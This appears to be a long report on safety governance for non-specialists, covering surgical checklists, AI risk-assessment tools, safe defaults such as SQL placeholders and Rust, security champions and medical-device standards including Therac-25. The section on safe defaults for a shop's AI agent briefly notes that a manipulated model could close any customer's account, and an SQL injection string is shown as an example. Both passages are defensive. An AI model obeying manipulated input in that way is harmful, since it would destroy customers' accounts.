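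Atul Gawande, one of the researchers behind the WHO study, suspected that a government mandate achieves little without a serious effort to change how surgical teams work. In his reply, in The Incidental Economist's *When checklists work and when they don’t*, he contrasts Ontario with Scotland, where death rates were flat for the three years before hospitals fully introduced the checklist and fell for the three years after. According to Health Quality Ontario's *The Challenge of Change*, Gawande also thought that the Ontario study covered too few operations, that many of them were too simple, and that three months was too soon to judge.

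Some of these objections are stronger than others. About 60% of the Ontario patients went home the same day, so most had little risk of dying. But among emergency patients, the death rate fell only from 4.51% to 4.12%, a drop that Urbach and colleagues found was not statistically significant. The province did not require formal team training, but 97 of the 101 hospitals ran an educational programme or made some other special effort when they introduced the checklist, though nobody knows how good these were.

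Improper use can be blamed for almost any failed intervention, so that explanation needs its own evidence. Urbach and colleagues describe some from a Dutch hospital. After the hospital made the checklist mandatory, staff completed it fully in only 39% of operations, and death rates fell only for patients whose checklists were complete. This doesn't prove that proper use matters, because a team rushing to save a patient's life is more likely to skip the checklist, and that patient is more likely to die anyway.

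The wider research has not settled the matter. The meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, consistently find that deaths and complications fall after hospitals introduce the WHO checklist. But *Safety of surgery*, a review of those meta-analyses, rated confidence in them as "critically low". Urbach and Gawande still disagreed about the checklist when Urbach, Dimick and colleagues debated it in the BMJ, a medical journal.

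The argument about Ontario may matter less for a technology company than for surgeons. If Gawande and Leape are right, checklists work when leaders put real effort into changing how teams behave, and do little when an authority requires a form and counts how many come back. Most companies would find the second approach much easier, so their results would probably be closer to Ontario's.

Surgeons also need a checklist only as a reminder, because they already know why antibiotics matter. A product manager may be reading about prompt injection for the first time on the checklist, and is then more like the reviewer who thought MD5 was a good choice.

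### Checklists and risk tools for AI products

In 2020, Madaio and colleagues developed an AI fairness checklist with 48 practitioners. They thought such a list could turn improvised efforts into a regular process and support employees who were already pressing for fairness on their own. They also warned that people might misuse checklists that did not fit their work. They studied what practitioners needed but did not test whether the checklist made products fairer.

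More recent tools are also designed to supply some of the missing knowledge. Privy guides people without privacy expertise through a privacy impact assessment, a structured report on how a product could harm people's privacy and what to do about it. Users describe the product, imagine how people might use or misuse it, choose the most important risks from a list of 12 types, and plan safeguards. One version is a document template, and the other uses a large language model (LLM) to suggest misuses and risks and to ask questions about possible safeguards.

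In *PRIVY*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave each version to 12 people who had worked on consumer AI products and were not privacy experts. Each person assessed one of two imaginary products, either an assistant that summarises online meetings or a feature that picks the audience for a social media post. Thirteen privacy experts then rated the reports without knowing which version had produced each one. On their six-point scale, 3 meant "slightly disagree" and 4 meant "slightly agree".

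| Statement the experts rated | LLM version | Template version |
|---|---|---|
| The risk is relevant to the product | 5.09 | 4.06 |
| The risk could have a significant impact | 5.46 | 4.49 |
| The plan is effective against the risk | 4.37 | 3.35 |
| The plan is practical | 4.42 | 3.42 |

The LLM version did about one point better on each of these measures, and all the differences were statistically significant. With either version, people were better at finding risks than at planning what to do about them. On average, experts did not quite agree that the template group's plans would work.

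The people who wrote the plans were more confident, rating them effective for 56 of the 72 risks across both versions. They found the two versions equally useful and easy to use, although the experts saw a clear difference in quality. As with the security checklists, users' satisfaction did not reliably indicate how good the results were.

Some participants copied the LLM's suggestions into their reports unchanged, so the experts were partly rating the model's work. This may not matter to a company that only wants a better report, but it is a problem for one that wants staff to learn to spot risks themselves. Some participants also worried that the suggestions would bias them or encourage less experienced colleagues to accept them uncritically. The model was OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Much stronger models are now available, and they would probably find more risks, but people would probably also accept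 their suggestions more readily.

Lee and colleagues had no group that worked without a tool. Given the code review experiment, the most useful comparison would be with people who get only one sentence asking them to look for privacy problems. That sentence might achieve much of what the template did in 40 minutes, and until it is tested, nobody can say how much the rest of the template adds.

RiskLens, another recent tool, compares a new product with a database of 2,034 AI incidents. It shows the user the most relevant ones, with scenarios for how something similar could happen again and suggestions for preventing it. For a digital wallet, it returned an incident in which users of a chatbot service could see other people's private conversations. The two products are very different, but both hold private information. A tool like this might show the shop's product manager a case of an agent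 deleting the wrong customer's data, which would probably be more persuasive than a question on a form.

For *RiskLens*, Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026) asked 21 graduate students and researchers to write a plan for assessing a product's risks, use the tool, and then revise the plan. The participants rated their revised plans higher on all 11 measures, including quality and confidence. However, the study had no control group, and no independent rater assessed the plans. People who spend an hour or two thinking about a plan and revising it will usually prefer the new version, with or without a tool. One participant said that the tool had replaced a "gut feeling" with something "more defensible", but this doesn't show that it led to better decisions.

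RiskLens also did well when GPT-4o compared its recommendations with those of a simpler search for similar text, but this test measured only which of two past incidents GPT-4o judged more relevant to a product. It preferred RiskLens's choice in 86.2% of comparisons. The figure rose to 91.4% after Tang and colleagues added 13 features based on participants' comments, such as whether an incident affected vulnerable groups. But they also changed the judging criteria to match those comments, so the rise does not show that the recommendations improved by that much. GPT-4o had also provided the ratings used to train RiskLens, which may have biased its judgments in RiskLens's favor. One of the researchers judged 50 of the pairs as a check and agreed with GPT-4o on 86% of them.

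None of this work on fairness, Privy or RiskLens measured whether products caused less harm after release. The tools may well prevent harm. There is decent evidence that people write better reports with Privy's LLM version, but those reports can prevent harm only if someone changes the product in response.

### Ticking the boxes

Critics of checklists worry that people will learn to complete them without thinking. A checklist completed this way is worse than none, because managers believe that someone has checked. A former Meta director made this complaint about some of the questionnaires its product teams completed, and Ontario's near-perfect compliance figures raise the same suspicion.

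Many AI developers publish a model card with each model, a document that is supposed to explain what the model is for and what its risks are. *RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) examined 450,000 model cards on Hugging Face and found that only 14% mentioned risks. Of those, 96% had copied the text word for word from other cards. Some copying is reasonable, since many models are small variations on an earlier one and share its weaknesses, but very few developers had written anything about the risks of their own version.

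A checklist filled in honestly can also fail because of what happens afterwards. One person who tried Privy predicted that developers' reports would never reach the company's leaders, because a developer "wouldn't want to get in trouble" for having missed something. Another said that developers can raise a privacy risk, but leaders decide whether to release the feature anyway.

Defenders of checklists can reply that a list may give people permission to stop as well as remind them what to do. A junior engineer who wants to delay a launch because something seems wrong has to argue with a product manager who has a deadline. If everyone agreed months earlier that a launch waits until a certain test has passed, the engineer only has to point out that it hasn't. The pause before the first cut in surgery may work partly this way, since it gives a nurse a moment when the whole team expects to hear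 about problems.

Whether a checklist helps non-specialists depends on how it is written. Suppose a shop's checklist asks, "Have you checked that the agent cannot close the wrong account?" A busy product manager will answer "yes" and probably believe it. The shop could instead tell the product manager to try to get the agent to close a stranger's account and attach a record of what happened. The checklist could also say that the engineer on call may hold the release if the record is missing or shows that the account was closed. The product manager could still cheat, but would have to fake a record, and the engineer would not need anyone's permission to object.

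This reply is plausible, but none of the experiments described here compared a checklist that lets someone stop the work with one that doesn't. People may also be formally allowed to stop the work but penalized for doing so. An engineer who is criticized in a performance review for delaying a release is unlikely to delay another.

A company could test whether its checklist works by using the method of the code review experiment. Every few months, someone could plant a known hazard in a launch proposal, such as an agent with access to every customer's account, and see whether the team that completes the checklist finds it and holds the launch. The person who planted the hazard would have to make sure it never reached customers. If teams tick every box but miss most of the planted hazards, the company has reason to doubt its other completed checklists.

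## Can safe defaults and embedded specialists reduce the need for individual judgment?

Some reviewers in the code review experiment looked at MD5 and saw nothing wrong with it. Their employer could teach them about password storage or write a better checklist. It could also give them a password tool that uses only a strong method. Such a tool is a safe default, meaning it gives the safer result unless someone deliberately changes it. Only the few people who build the tool would need to know which methods are weak.

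### How a placeholder stops SQL injection

SQL is the language in which programs give commands to many databases. Suppose the online shop has a page where customers type their email address to close their account. The program pastes the address into a command:

`DELETE FROM accounts WHERE email = 'ana@example.com'`

The quotation marks show the database where the address begins and ends, and it deletes Ana's account. An attacker instead types `x' OR '1'='1`, and the program pastes that in:

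`DELETE FROM accounts WHERE email = 'x' OR '1'='1'`

The attacker's first quotation mark ends the address early, so the database reads the rest as part of the command. It then deletes every account, because the condition "the email is 'x' or 1 equals 1" is always true.

A safer interface sends the command and the address separately. The program first sends `DELETE FROM accounts WHERE email = ?`, where the question mark is a placeholder, and the database works out what the command will do. The program then sends what the customer typed, which can no longer change the command's meaning. The database looks for a customer whose email address is literally `x' OR '1'='1`, finds nobody and deletes nothing.

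This interface protects an engineer who has never heard of SQL injection, but only if the engineer uses it, and many databases still accept pasted commands. In a submission to NIST, Google describes query interfaces that go further and stop its developers from writing code that could be open to the attack. Developers can bypass the check only in rare, clearly labelled sections of code, which an expert must review.

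Even the safe version deletes Ana's account if a stranger types her address. The placeholder prevents one mistake, but someone still has to decide who may close an account.

### Google's web applications

Google has used the same approach against cross-site scripting, in which text that one person types into a website runs as a program in another person's browser. At the shop, a customer could type a short program in the "name" field, and it would run when a support worker opened the account. Google had trained developers to avoid this flaw and reviewed their code, and this helped but did not reliably prevent it. *If It's Not Secure, It Should Not Compile* (2021), a Google paper, concludes that inspection and testing cannot give high confidence that a complex web application is free of the flaw.

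Google therefore built the protection into its web frameworks, the ready-made software its developers use to build applications. According to Google's *Secure by Design*, reports of cross-site scripting have fallen more than tenfold, even though the company now runs many more applications. The hundreds of applications built on its most secure framework together had fewer than one report a year over three years. The security team maintains 21 protections that developers don't need to know about. One blocks forged requests from other web pages, which most of the freelancers in the Upwork experiment failed to stop.

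Some of the reports come from outsiders whom Google pays to find flaws. Google raised those payments over the period, so the fall in reports is probably not due to people searching less. The teams that adopted the framework may have been more careful than others, and Google does not compare them with otherwise similar teams. Still, the framework probably caused most of the fall, because the fall is very large and the framework directly blocks the mistake.

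### Memory-safe languages in Android

In languages such as C and C++, developers manage memory themselves, and a small mistake can let an attacker read or overwrite data that the program should protect. Memory-safe languages, such as Rust, Java and Kotlin, prevent most of these mistakes. Around 2019, the Android team began writing more of its new code in memory-safe languages and left most of the old code unchanged.

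Android had 223 memory-safety vulnerabilities in 2019 and 85 in 2022, according to Google figures reported by the security company ThreatDown. Google (2024) counted 27 by September 2024 and projected 36 for the full year, 84% fewer than in 2019. Over the same period, memory-safety vulnerabilities fell from 76% to 24% of all Android vulnerabilities. Vander Stoep (2025) reports in *Rust in Android* that the share dropped below 20% in 2025. The counts are better evidence than the shares, because a share can also fall when other flaws become more common.

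The new languages were not the only reason vulnerabilities fell. Code gets safer with age as people find and fix its flaws, and Google estimates that five-year-old code has 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. The switch helped mainly by reducing how much new C and C++ was written while the old code aged. Vulnerabilities also fell faster than Google had predicted in a simulation, perhaps because the company was making its C and C++ code safer at the same time.

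Vander Stoep reports 0.2 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines of Rust, compared with about 1,000 for C and C++. The Rust figure is based on a single flaw in about five million lines, which Google caught before release. Even if the true rate were 1.1 per million lines, about the highest consistent with finding one flaw, it would be some 900 times lower than the C and C++ rate. A bigger problem than the small sample is that people have had many more years to find flaws in the C and C++ code. Rust's real advantage may therefore be well below a thousandfold and still be very large.

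Rust seems to have saved developers time, which gives them less reason to resist it as a safe default. Vander Stoep reports that Rust changes spend about 25% less time in code review than C++ changes, and that the team withdraws medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. Many developers on the team write both languages, which makes the comparison fairer, though they may choose Rust for different kinds of work.

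About 4% of Android's Rust code is in sections marked "unsafe", where developers can do things the language normally forbids, for instance to control hardware. In 2025 Google was preparing a course on how to write these sections. Developers still need training when the defaults are safe, but most of it can go to those who work on the exceptions.

### Central teams and security champions

Many companies have a central team of security specialists who build these tools and keep them up to date. Some also have security champions, members of product teams who take on extra security duties. A champion can answer colleagues' everyday questions and should know when to call the specialists.

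The Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM) is a long-running study of what companies do to make their software secure. Black Duck's *BSIMM14* (2023) covers 130 companies, which together have about 3,600 central specialists, 7,500 champions and 270,000 developers. That is one specialist for every 75 developers and one champion for every 36, so a company with 200 developers would have two or three specialists and five or six champions. These companies chose to have their security programmes assessed, so the typical company probably has fewer per developer.

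In that edition, 80 of the 130 companies (62%) had champions. The next edition's scorecard, in Black Duck's *Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM)*, shows 67 of 121 (55%). The small drop may only reflect which companies took part. Black Duck's *BSIMM16 Report* (2026), the latest edition, covers 111 organizations, with 223,700 developers according to Digital IT News' *Black Duck Releases BSIMM16 on AI and Compliance Shifts in AppSec*. In a summary of its findings, Black Duck says more advanced companies are moving from general courses towards guidance built into developers' tools.

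Companies with champions tend to score higher. Information Security Buzz reports that about 90% of the top-scoring fifth in the 2025 edition had a champions programme, compared with about a third of the bottom fifth. Synopsys, which used to publish the study, wrote that such programmes have a "measurable impact", but the 2023 report says there is not enough data to tell cause from effect.

Higher-scoring companies also have older security programmes, so they have had more time to recruit champions and build up other parts of their programmes. Among 49 companies that BSIMM assessed twice, the number with champions rose from 13 to 37 in just under three years, and the average score rose by 40%. But these companies were expanding many parts of their programmes at once.

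A more basic problem is that the score counts security activities rather than flaws, so a company could score well and still ship insecure software. BSIMM is a good source on how companies organise security work, but it offers only weak evidence on whether champions make products safer.

A champion also has the same deadlines as the rest of the team, and often the same manager. Makers of health software in England have to name a clinical safety officer, but a champion may have no formal say in whether a product ships.

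### Workshops with product managers

Champions are often developers, but the product manager usually decides whether there is time to fix the problems they find. Weir, Becker and Blair (2023), in *Incorporating Software Security*, tested workshops meant to help developers and product managers make these decisions together, even without a security specialist. In trials with 88 developers in eight organizations, the developers identified threats to their product and looked for ways to persuade product managers that the improvements were worth making.

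The participants needed little guidance to identify threats. The workshops seemed to work best for groups with limited security expertise, and when the team's own leader ran them. These results are encouraging for companies like the shop, which have no specialist to send.

The researchers judged the workshops from interviews and what people said during the sessions. That is reasonable evidence that teams discussed security and gave it more priority, but it does not show whether their products ended up with fewer flaws.

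Making a case to the product manager seems especially useful for AI products. At the shop, an engineer who warns about "excessive permissions" may not persuade anyone, but a product manager with no safety training can weigh 20 wrongful closures a month against the week's work it would take to make them reversible.

### Safe defaults for an AI agent

SQL injection can be prevented because a database can keep commands separate from data. A language model cannot reliably do this, because it reads the shop's instructions and the customer's message as one stream of text. The most dependable limits are therefore in the tools' code, like the refund tool's $100 limit.

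If the engineer lets the model fill in the account number for the tool that closes accounts, a mistaken or manipulated model can close anyone's account. The engineer could instead make the tool take the number from the customer's login and give the model no way to supply a different one. The agent could then close only the account of the person who is logged in, whatever anyone writes in the chat or the system prompt. It could still close that account by mistake, so the shop would also want closures to be reversible.

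The IBM developers whom Lee and colleagues interviewed had built similar limits. Nine of the 35 controlled which data and tools their agents could reach, in some cases by giving an agent only the permissions of the person using it. Seven had users confirm, approve or revise what the agent planned to do, and one team designed its agent so that "whatever the agent does can be undone". Eleven filtered the agent's inputs or outputs, for example by replacing personal information with dummy data.

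One of these developers complained that limits like these can make an agent less useful. For example, a filter that hides sensitive numbers causes trouble at a bank, where a customer may need to see a transaction ID. Another team turned its agent into a "predefined workflow", which made it more predictable but took away much of the reason for using an agent.

Some limits are much more disruptive than others, though. Letting the shop's agent close only the logged-in customer's account disrupts very little, because customers rarely have a good reason to close someone else's. Asking them to confirm every $5 refund would annoy them and teach them to click "yes" without reading, so they might do the same when the agent asks about closing their account. A team could start by removing abilities that almost nobody needs, and save confirmation for actions that are rare and hard to reverse.

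### Did Amazon require senior approval for AI-assisted changes?

Companies also use AI to write and change their own software, and one possible safeguard is to have a senior engineer approve changes that junior colleagues make with its help. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon was introducing such a rule after a series of outages in its online shop. Amazon denies introducing the rule, so the case is not proof that a large company has adopted it.

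During one outage that month, more than 22,000 users reported problems, and customers could not check out or see prices. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) relays the Financial Times's account of an internal email from Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president. Treadwell reportedly wrote that a meeting would cover new guardrails, including senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers. Amazon told Rogelberg that these engineers do not need such approval. According to Fortune (2026), the Financial Times also saw two versions of a document prepared for the meeting. The first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in the incidents, but this had been removed from the second.

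Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, it says, an engineer followed "inaccurate advice that an agent inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Yet Amazon also described the cause as "unrelated to AI", and blamed systems that had let a user's error spread too widely. It is hard to see how bad advice from an AI agent can be unrelated to AI, but Amazon makes a good point about its systems. Engineers will sometimes follow bad advice, whether from an AI agent, a wiki or a colleague, and applying each change to a small share of customers first would limit the damage in every case.

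If Amazon's account is correct, a rule about AI-written code would not have covered this incident. A rule about all AI-assisted changes might have prevented it, but only if the engineer had mentioned the agent's advice and the senior engineer had known the wiki was out of date.

Requiring approval for every change would also take a lot of time. If a senior engineer reviews the work of eight colleagues, each of whom makes five changes a day with AI, then at ten minutes per change the reviews would take six hours and forty minutes a day. The engineer would probably start approving changes without reading them properly. The rule makes more sense for the few changes that could stop customers from checking out.

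### Who chooses the default, and who can switch it off?

A safe default moves a decision from many people to a few, who can still get it wrong. Blocking SQL injection by default is an easy choice, because customers have no good reason to send commands to the shop's database. Choosing how long to keep a closed account's data is harder. The shop's thirty-day grace period helps people who closed their account by mistake, but it prolongs the danger for a woman who wants all her data deleted today because her former partner knows her password.

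A company-wide default also repeats any mistake in every product that uses it. If each team chose its own grace period, some would choose badly, but probably not all in the same way. But the company can fix every product by correcting the shared default once, which is how Google adds new web protections without asking each team to do anything.

Product staff may also be able to switch a default off. Suppose parents complain that they cannot close their children's accounts, because the tool works only on the account of the person who is logged in. The product manager asks for an exception, and the engineer adds a setting that lets the model supply any account number. The setting solves the parents' problem but brings back the original hazard for every customer.

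Google's requirement that an expert review each exception would probably catch this. The shop has no such expert, but it could require a second person to approve the setting, record the reason and make the setting expire after a month. It should also count the requests, because the default is probably wrong if half the teams want an exception, while a single team in 50 may have an unusual product.

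A default can also stop working without anyone changing it. Suppose the shop later lets the agent merge duplicate accounts. A merge removes one of the two accounts without using the closing tool, so the login check and grace period do not apply. Someone on the team has to notice that merging two accounts also closes one of them.

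## How do medical device makers govern decisions by non-specialists?

The shop's tool for merging accounts would bypass the safeguards on its tool for closing them. In the 1980s a Canadian manufacturer made a similar mistake with a radiation therapy machine for cancer patients. It reused old software but left out much of the hardware that had kept the software's errors harmless, and patients died. Device makers now work under rules about who is competent to judge a risk, who reviews that judgment and who decides how much risk is acceptable.

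### The Therac-25 accidents

Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave massive overdoses to at least six patients in the United States and Canada. Three died from the overdoses or related complications. In *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the events from lawsuits and government records, but they could learn little about how the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had developed the software.

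The machine treated patients with electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment needs an electron beam about 100 times stronger, because a filter that evens out the X-rays also absorbs most of them. If the strong beam comes on while the filter is not in place, the patient receives far too much radiation.

In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays by mistake and corrected it to "e" for electrons within the eight seconds or so that the machine took to set its magnets. The software did not register the correction properly, so some parts of the machine were set for electrons and others for X-rays. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain, and a reading that showed an underdose. Operators were used to harmless stoppages, so she pressed the key to continue. The patient had been prescribed 180 rads, and later simulations estimated that he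 received 16,500 to 25,000. He died five months after the treatment. The same error killed another patient at the centre.

The older Therac-20 contained this error too, but it injured nobody because separate protective circuits stopped the beam from turning on. At the University of Chicago, new students kept blowing the machine's fuses by editing treatments in unusual ways. AECL had decided not to duplicate all of those protective circuits in the Therac-25, and relied more on software.

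One person wrote the software for AECL's Therac-25 radiation therapy machine over several years, starting from the code of an earlier machine. AECL employees questioned in a lawsuit could not provide any information about the programmer's education or experience. AECL's 1983 safety analysis apparently left out programming errors. It put the chance that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without justifying the figure. A manager told hospitals that AECL had tested the software for 2,700 hours, then explained under questioning that this meant 2,700 hours of use.

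AECL also handled the early reports badly. After the first overdose, the hospital's physicist asked whether the machine could deliver an electron beam without spreading it out, and AECL's engineers said it could not. After the next overdose, in Ontario, AECL blamed a faulty switch, although it could not reproduce the fault. It changed the switch system and claimed safety had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000 times. Staff at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, later cited that claim as a reason they had not suspected the machine when a patient developed burns.

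In November 1985, Canada's radiation regulator asked AECL to make certain faults end the treatment, so that operators could not press a key and continue. AECL instead cut the number of times they could continue from five to three. The Tyler hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator to discover that fast typing triggered the fault, which AECL had not done.

Leveson and Turner blame the overdoses on AECL's failure to follow up reports, its overconfidence in the software, the missing hardware, the unrealistic risk figures and what they presume was poor software engineering, rather than on one programmer. "There is always another software bug," they write, and fixing the Tyler error would not have prevented the last overdose, at Yakima in 1987, which had a different software cause. They also argue that people who write safety-critical software need more training and experience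 than other programmers. But a better-trained programmer would still have made some mistakes, and the decision to leave out the protective circuits would have made those dangerous too.

### Who is competent, who reviews and who sets the limit?

Design controls are the documented planning, review, testing and approval steps that a company must follow when it designs a medical device. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) added them to its quality rules in 1996. The company writes down what users need and turns this into a specification. It then checks that the product meets the specification (verification) and the users' needs (validation). Later design changes also go through review and approval. Verification might have shown that the Therac-25 set its magnets as specified. Validation with experienced operators, who type fast, would have had a better chance of exposing the Tyler error.

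Since 2 February 2026, the US FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* (2026) has incorporated ISO 13485, an international standard for quality management at device companies. An FDA spokesperson told RAPS, in *FDA issues QMSR final rule with 2 year transition*, that the agency did not see this as adding requirements. She said the old rule already mentioned risk analysis and the new one makes it explicit throughout. Many companies also follow ISO 14971, which covers risk management, and IEC 62304, which covers software.

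Under these documents, a company has to show that its staff are competent. ISO 13485 says the company must decide what competence each job needs, provide training where people lack it, and check whether the training worked. Only counting how many people finished a course would not be enough. The checks should be more thorough for riskier work.

In its guidance on ISO 14971, ISO (2020) lists the kinds of people who might take part in risk management and what each should know, so no one person has to know everything. An engineer knows how the device works, a clinician knows how people use it in practice and what harm could follow, and whoever handles complaints knows what has gone wrong with it in use. Someone who owns the process needs to know risk management itself, and ISO suggests that the education of such experts could include probability, ethics and methods for checking that safeguards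 work. BSI, the British standards body, adds in *Medical device risk management by ISO 14971* that staff need tools and time for this work as well as training. At the online shop, the engineer who knows that closing an account also deletes the receipts would have a place in this process without being a safety specialist.

The rules on independent review are weaker, and the US wording has become looser. The old US design controls required every design review to include someone with no direct responsibility for the stage under review. ISO 13485 requires people from the functions concerned, plus other specialists, but does not expressly require anyone independent of the work. Under ISO 14971, the company's plan names who can approve risk decisions, and those people may belong to the team. A careful company will probably still include an independent reviewer.

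Management must decide how much risk is acceptable, because ISO 14971 sets no level itself (ISO, 2019). Top management must write a policy for setting the criteria, taking account of regulations, international standards, the current state of the art and the concerns of the people affected. The company that profits from a device therefore still decides how many injuries it will tolerate. But executives make that decision in writing and for a whole type of product, so a product manager close to a launch cannot quietly choose a more convenient limit.

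IEC 62304 sorts software into three classes according to the worst injury it could contribute to, and requires more work for the more dangerous classes. It covers the steps in much more detail than who should carry them out, because the company's quality system is supposed to cover competence. A company classifying its software must assume the software will fail and consider what would happen then, so a failure estimate like AECL's one in 100 billion would not affect the classification.

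The standard also covers software that the company did not develop under it, such as a component from another supplier. For the more dangerous classes, the company has to state what it needs from that component and review the supplier's published list of known faults. Companies that build products on another developer's AI model are in much the same position, though few model developers publish a fault list that would be very useful for such a review.

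### A mistyped dose

Suppose a company makes an infusion pump, which delivers a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. A nurse means to give a strong painkiller at 2.0 millilitres an hour but leaves out the decimal point and types 20. The numbers in this example are invented.

The company begins with the intended use, which covers the drug, the patients, the users and the setting. It also considers misuse resulting from readily predictable human behaviour, such as a tired nurse mistyping a number. The hazard is the drug itself, and what ISO calls the hazardous situation is a patient being connected to a pump running ten times too fast.

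Next the company estimates the risk. The severity is high because too much of this painkiller can stop a patient's breathing. As for the probability, if hospitals use the pumps for 200,000 infusions a year and nurses mistype the rate in one of every 1,000, they make 200 errors. If nurses notice nine in ten before starting the pump, 20 patients receive the wrong dose, and if a quarter of those are seriously injured, the pump is involved in five serious injuries a year. The company has set a limit of two a year, following its top management's policy.

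It then looks for safeguards in the same order that ISO/IEC set for other products, starting with safe design. The EU's earlier device rules also included this order, in *Annex I Essential Requirements*. *Risk minimization*, by the consultancy Johner Institute, gives a battery-powered device as an example of safe design, because it cannot give anyone a shock from the mains.

The safest design would be a pump that physically cannot run faster than five millilitres an hour. Hospitals want to use the same pump for fluids that need a much higher rate, so the company rejects that design and records why. It instead chooses a protective measure in which the nurse picks the drug from a list and the pump blocks any rate above the maximum for that drug. The team expects nurses to skip the list for 20% of infusions.

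| Arrangement (invented figures) | Patients given the wrong dose each year | Serious injuries each year |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 20 | 5 |
| A warning in the manual, if it prevents one error in ten | 18 | 4.5 |
| A limit for each drug, if nurses use the list for 80% of infusions | 4 | 1 |
| The same limit, if nurses use the list for 50% of infusions | 10 | 2.5 |

The warning alone would leave the pump's risk well above the company's limit. With the drug list, the residual risk is one serious injury a year, which is within the limit. The team still has to check whether the list creates new risks. A nurse could pick the wrong drug from it, or the pump could refuse a dose that a patient with severe pain needs. If the product manager proposes an override button to allow such doses, the team has to estimate the risk again, because nurses might start to press it out of habit.

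Before the pump goes on sale, people named in the plan check that the team followed it, that the overall residual risk is acceptable, and that the company is ready to collect information from hospitals. The company also tells users about the significant risks that remain.

A year later, the pumps' logs show that nurses used the list for only half of infusions. By the company's estimates, that rate of use would lead to 2.5 serious injuries a year, which is over the limit. This is enough to reopen the analysis without waiting for an injury or debating whether the problem is serious enough. The company might make the list quicker to use, or require nurses to enter a drug before the pump will start.

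The example depends on guesses such as one error per 1,000 infusions, and Leveson and Turner warn against trusting such figures. People tend to leave whatever is hard to quantify out of risk analyses, as AECL did with its software. A guess is much less dangerous if the company later checks it against what happens in hospitals.

### Two people with their names on the file

Some rules also require a company to name a person responsible for compliance or safety. In the EU, a device maker must have a person responsible for regulatory compliance. *Guidance on Article 15 of the medical device regulation (MDR)* (2023), from MDCG, a group of national regulators, explains the role. In England, the DCB0129 standard requires makers of health software to appoint a clinical safety officer, and its companion, DCB0160, requires the same of hospitals and other organisations that use the software.

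| | EU compliance person | English clinical safety officer |
|---|---|---|
| Qualifications | A relevant degree and a year's experience in device regulation or quality management, or four years' experience | A senior clinician with current professional registration |
| Duties | Ensure that the company checks devices before release, keeps its documents up to date, monitors devices after sale and reports serious incidents | Oversee the assessment of clinical risks and approve the safety documents |
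| Who remains responsible for the product | The manufacturer | Top management |

The EU role requires knowledge of regulation, and an engineer or lawyer who has never treated a patient can fill it. MDCG expects recent and substantial experience, and would not accept somebody who had only filed documents and shadowed a colleague. NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* explains that the English role requires clinical knowledge. A nurse or doctor in that role might ask how staff will use the pump's drug list during a night shift, a question that a regulatory expert could easily miss.

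Neither role comes with a clear veto. The EU compliance person must ensure that the company makes the proper checks before releasing a device, and may do this by auditing a sample of documents. Under the regulation, this person must "suffer no disadvantage" for doing the job properly, and MDCG gives dismissal as an example of a disadvantage. An engineer who delays an AI launch rarely has such protection. A company with fewer than 50 staff and modest revenue may use an outside expert, as long as the expert is always available to it. The online shop could copy that arrangement fairly cheaply.

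The clinical safety officer's main power is to sign off safety documents. *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 1* (2025), by the clinical safety consultancy Safehand, describes a "very personal sense of jeopardy" among clinicians who have to approve them. But Safehand's *The Clinical Safety Officer* notes that top management remains accountable, contrary to what people often say. Having to sign may make clinicians think harder, but they still have to persuade top management.

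No study described here measures how many manufacturers appoint a properly qualified EU compliance person, or how often that person changes a decision. The evidence from England is much more extensive, and it is discouraging. *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, by Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues, reports the results of freedom of information requests sent in early 2025 to 239 organisations in the National Health Service (NHS). The replies covered 14,747 uses of digital tools, counting a tool once for each organisation that used it. Of the uses with enough information to tell, 17.3% had safety documents from both the manufacturer and the organisation using the tool, and 70.1% had documents from neither.

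These figures are better evidence about NHS organisations than about manufacturers. Organisations had no record of the manufacturer's document for about three-quarters of the tools, but one said it did not ask suppliers for the document when buying software, and others may have received it and not kept it. Trusts also disagreed about what counted as a digital tool, with one reporting three and another 1,115. Thirteen organisations said all their tools had both documents, and one of them had 50 tools, so compliance is possible with a moderate number of tools.

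Lack of time probably explains part of the gap. In August 2026 BMJ Group summarised a follow-up study by the same researchers, which found that each organisation had on average about one full-time clinical safety officer. The earlier study found about 83 tools per organisation, so an officer working 220 days a year would have less than three days for each tool. In practice, most officers did the work alongside another job. Oskrochi and colleagues put officers' training at only 9 to 12 hours, much of it online, and say from experience that a good officer needs the confidence to challenge senior people. Two of the researchers sell clinical safety services, so they have an interest in finding a shortage, but the counts came from the NHS organisations.

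Enforcement has been weak too. Oskrochi and colleagues call the standards a legal requirement, but NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* describes a softer duty for health bodies to "have regard to" them. Future versions will probably use newer powers to require compliance. A consultation on the changes closed on 11 September 2026, according to the NHS's *Clinical Risk Management* page. In focus groups that NHS England held in 2025, manufacturers, health organisations and safety officers all wanted to keep the standards mandatory and consistently said the current means of enforcement were insufficient.

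### Do the rules prevent harm?

A company can follow every rule and still sell a dangerous device. Oskrochi and colleagues point out that some safety documents are barely altered templates or copies from another organisation, much as surgical teams can tick a checklist without having the conversation it is meant to prompt. They counted documents and did not measure harm, so their study does not show whether tools without documents hurt more patients than tools with them.

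The FDA studied device recalls from October 1983 to September 1989, attributed about 44% of the quality problems behind them to the design of the device, and concluded that proper design controls might have prevented these problems. The FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) attributes 242 of 3,140 recalls between 1992 and 1998 to software failures. In 192 of the 242 (79%), a change made after the product went on sale had introduced the defect.

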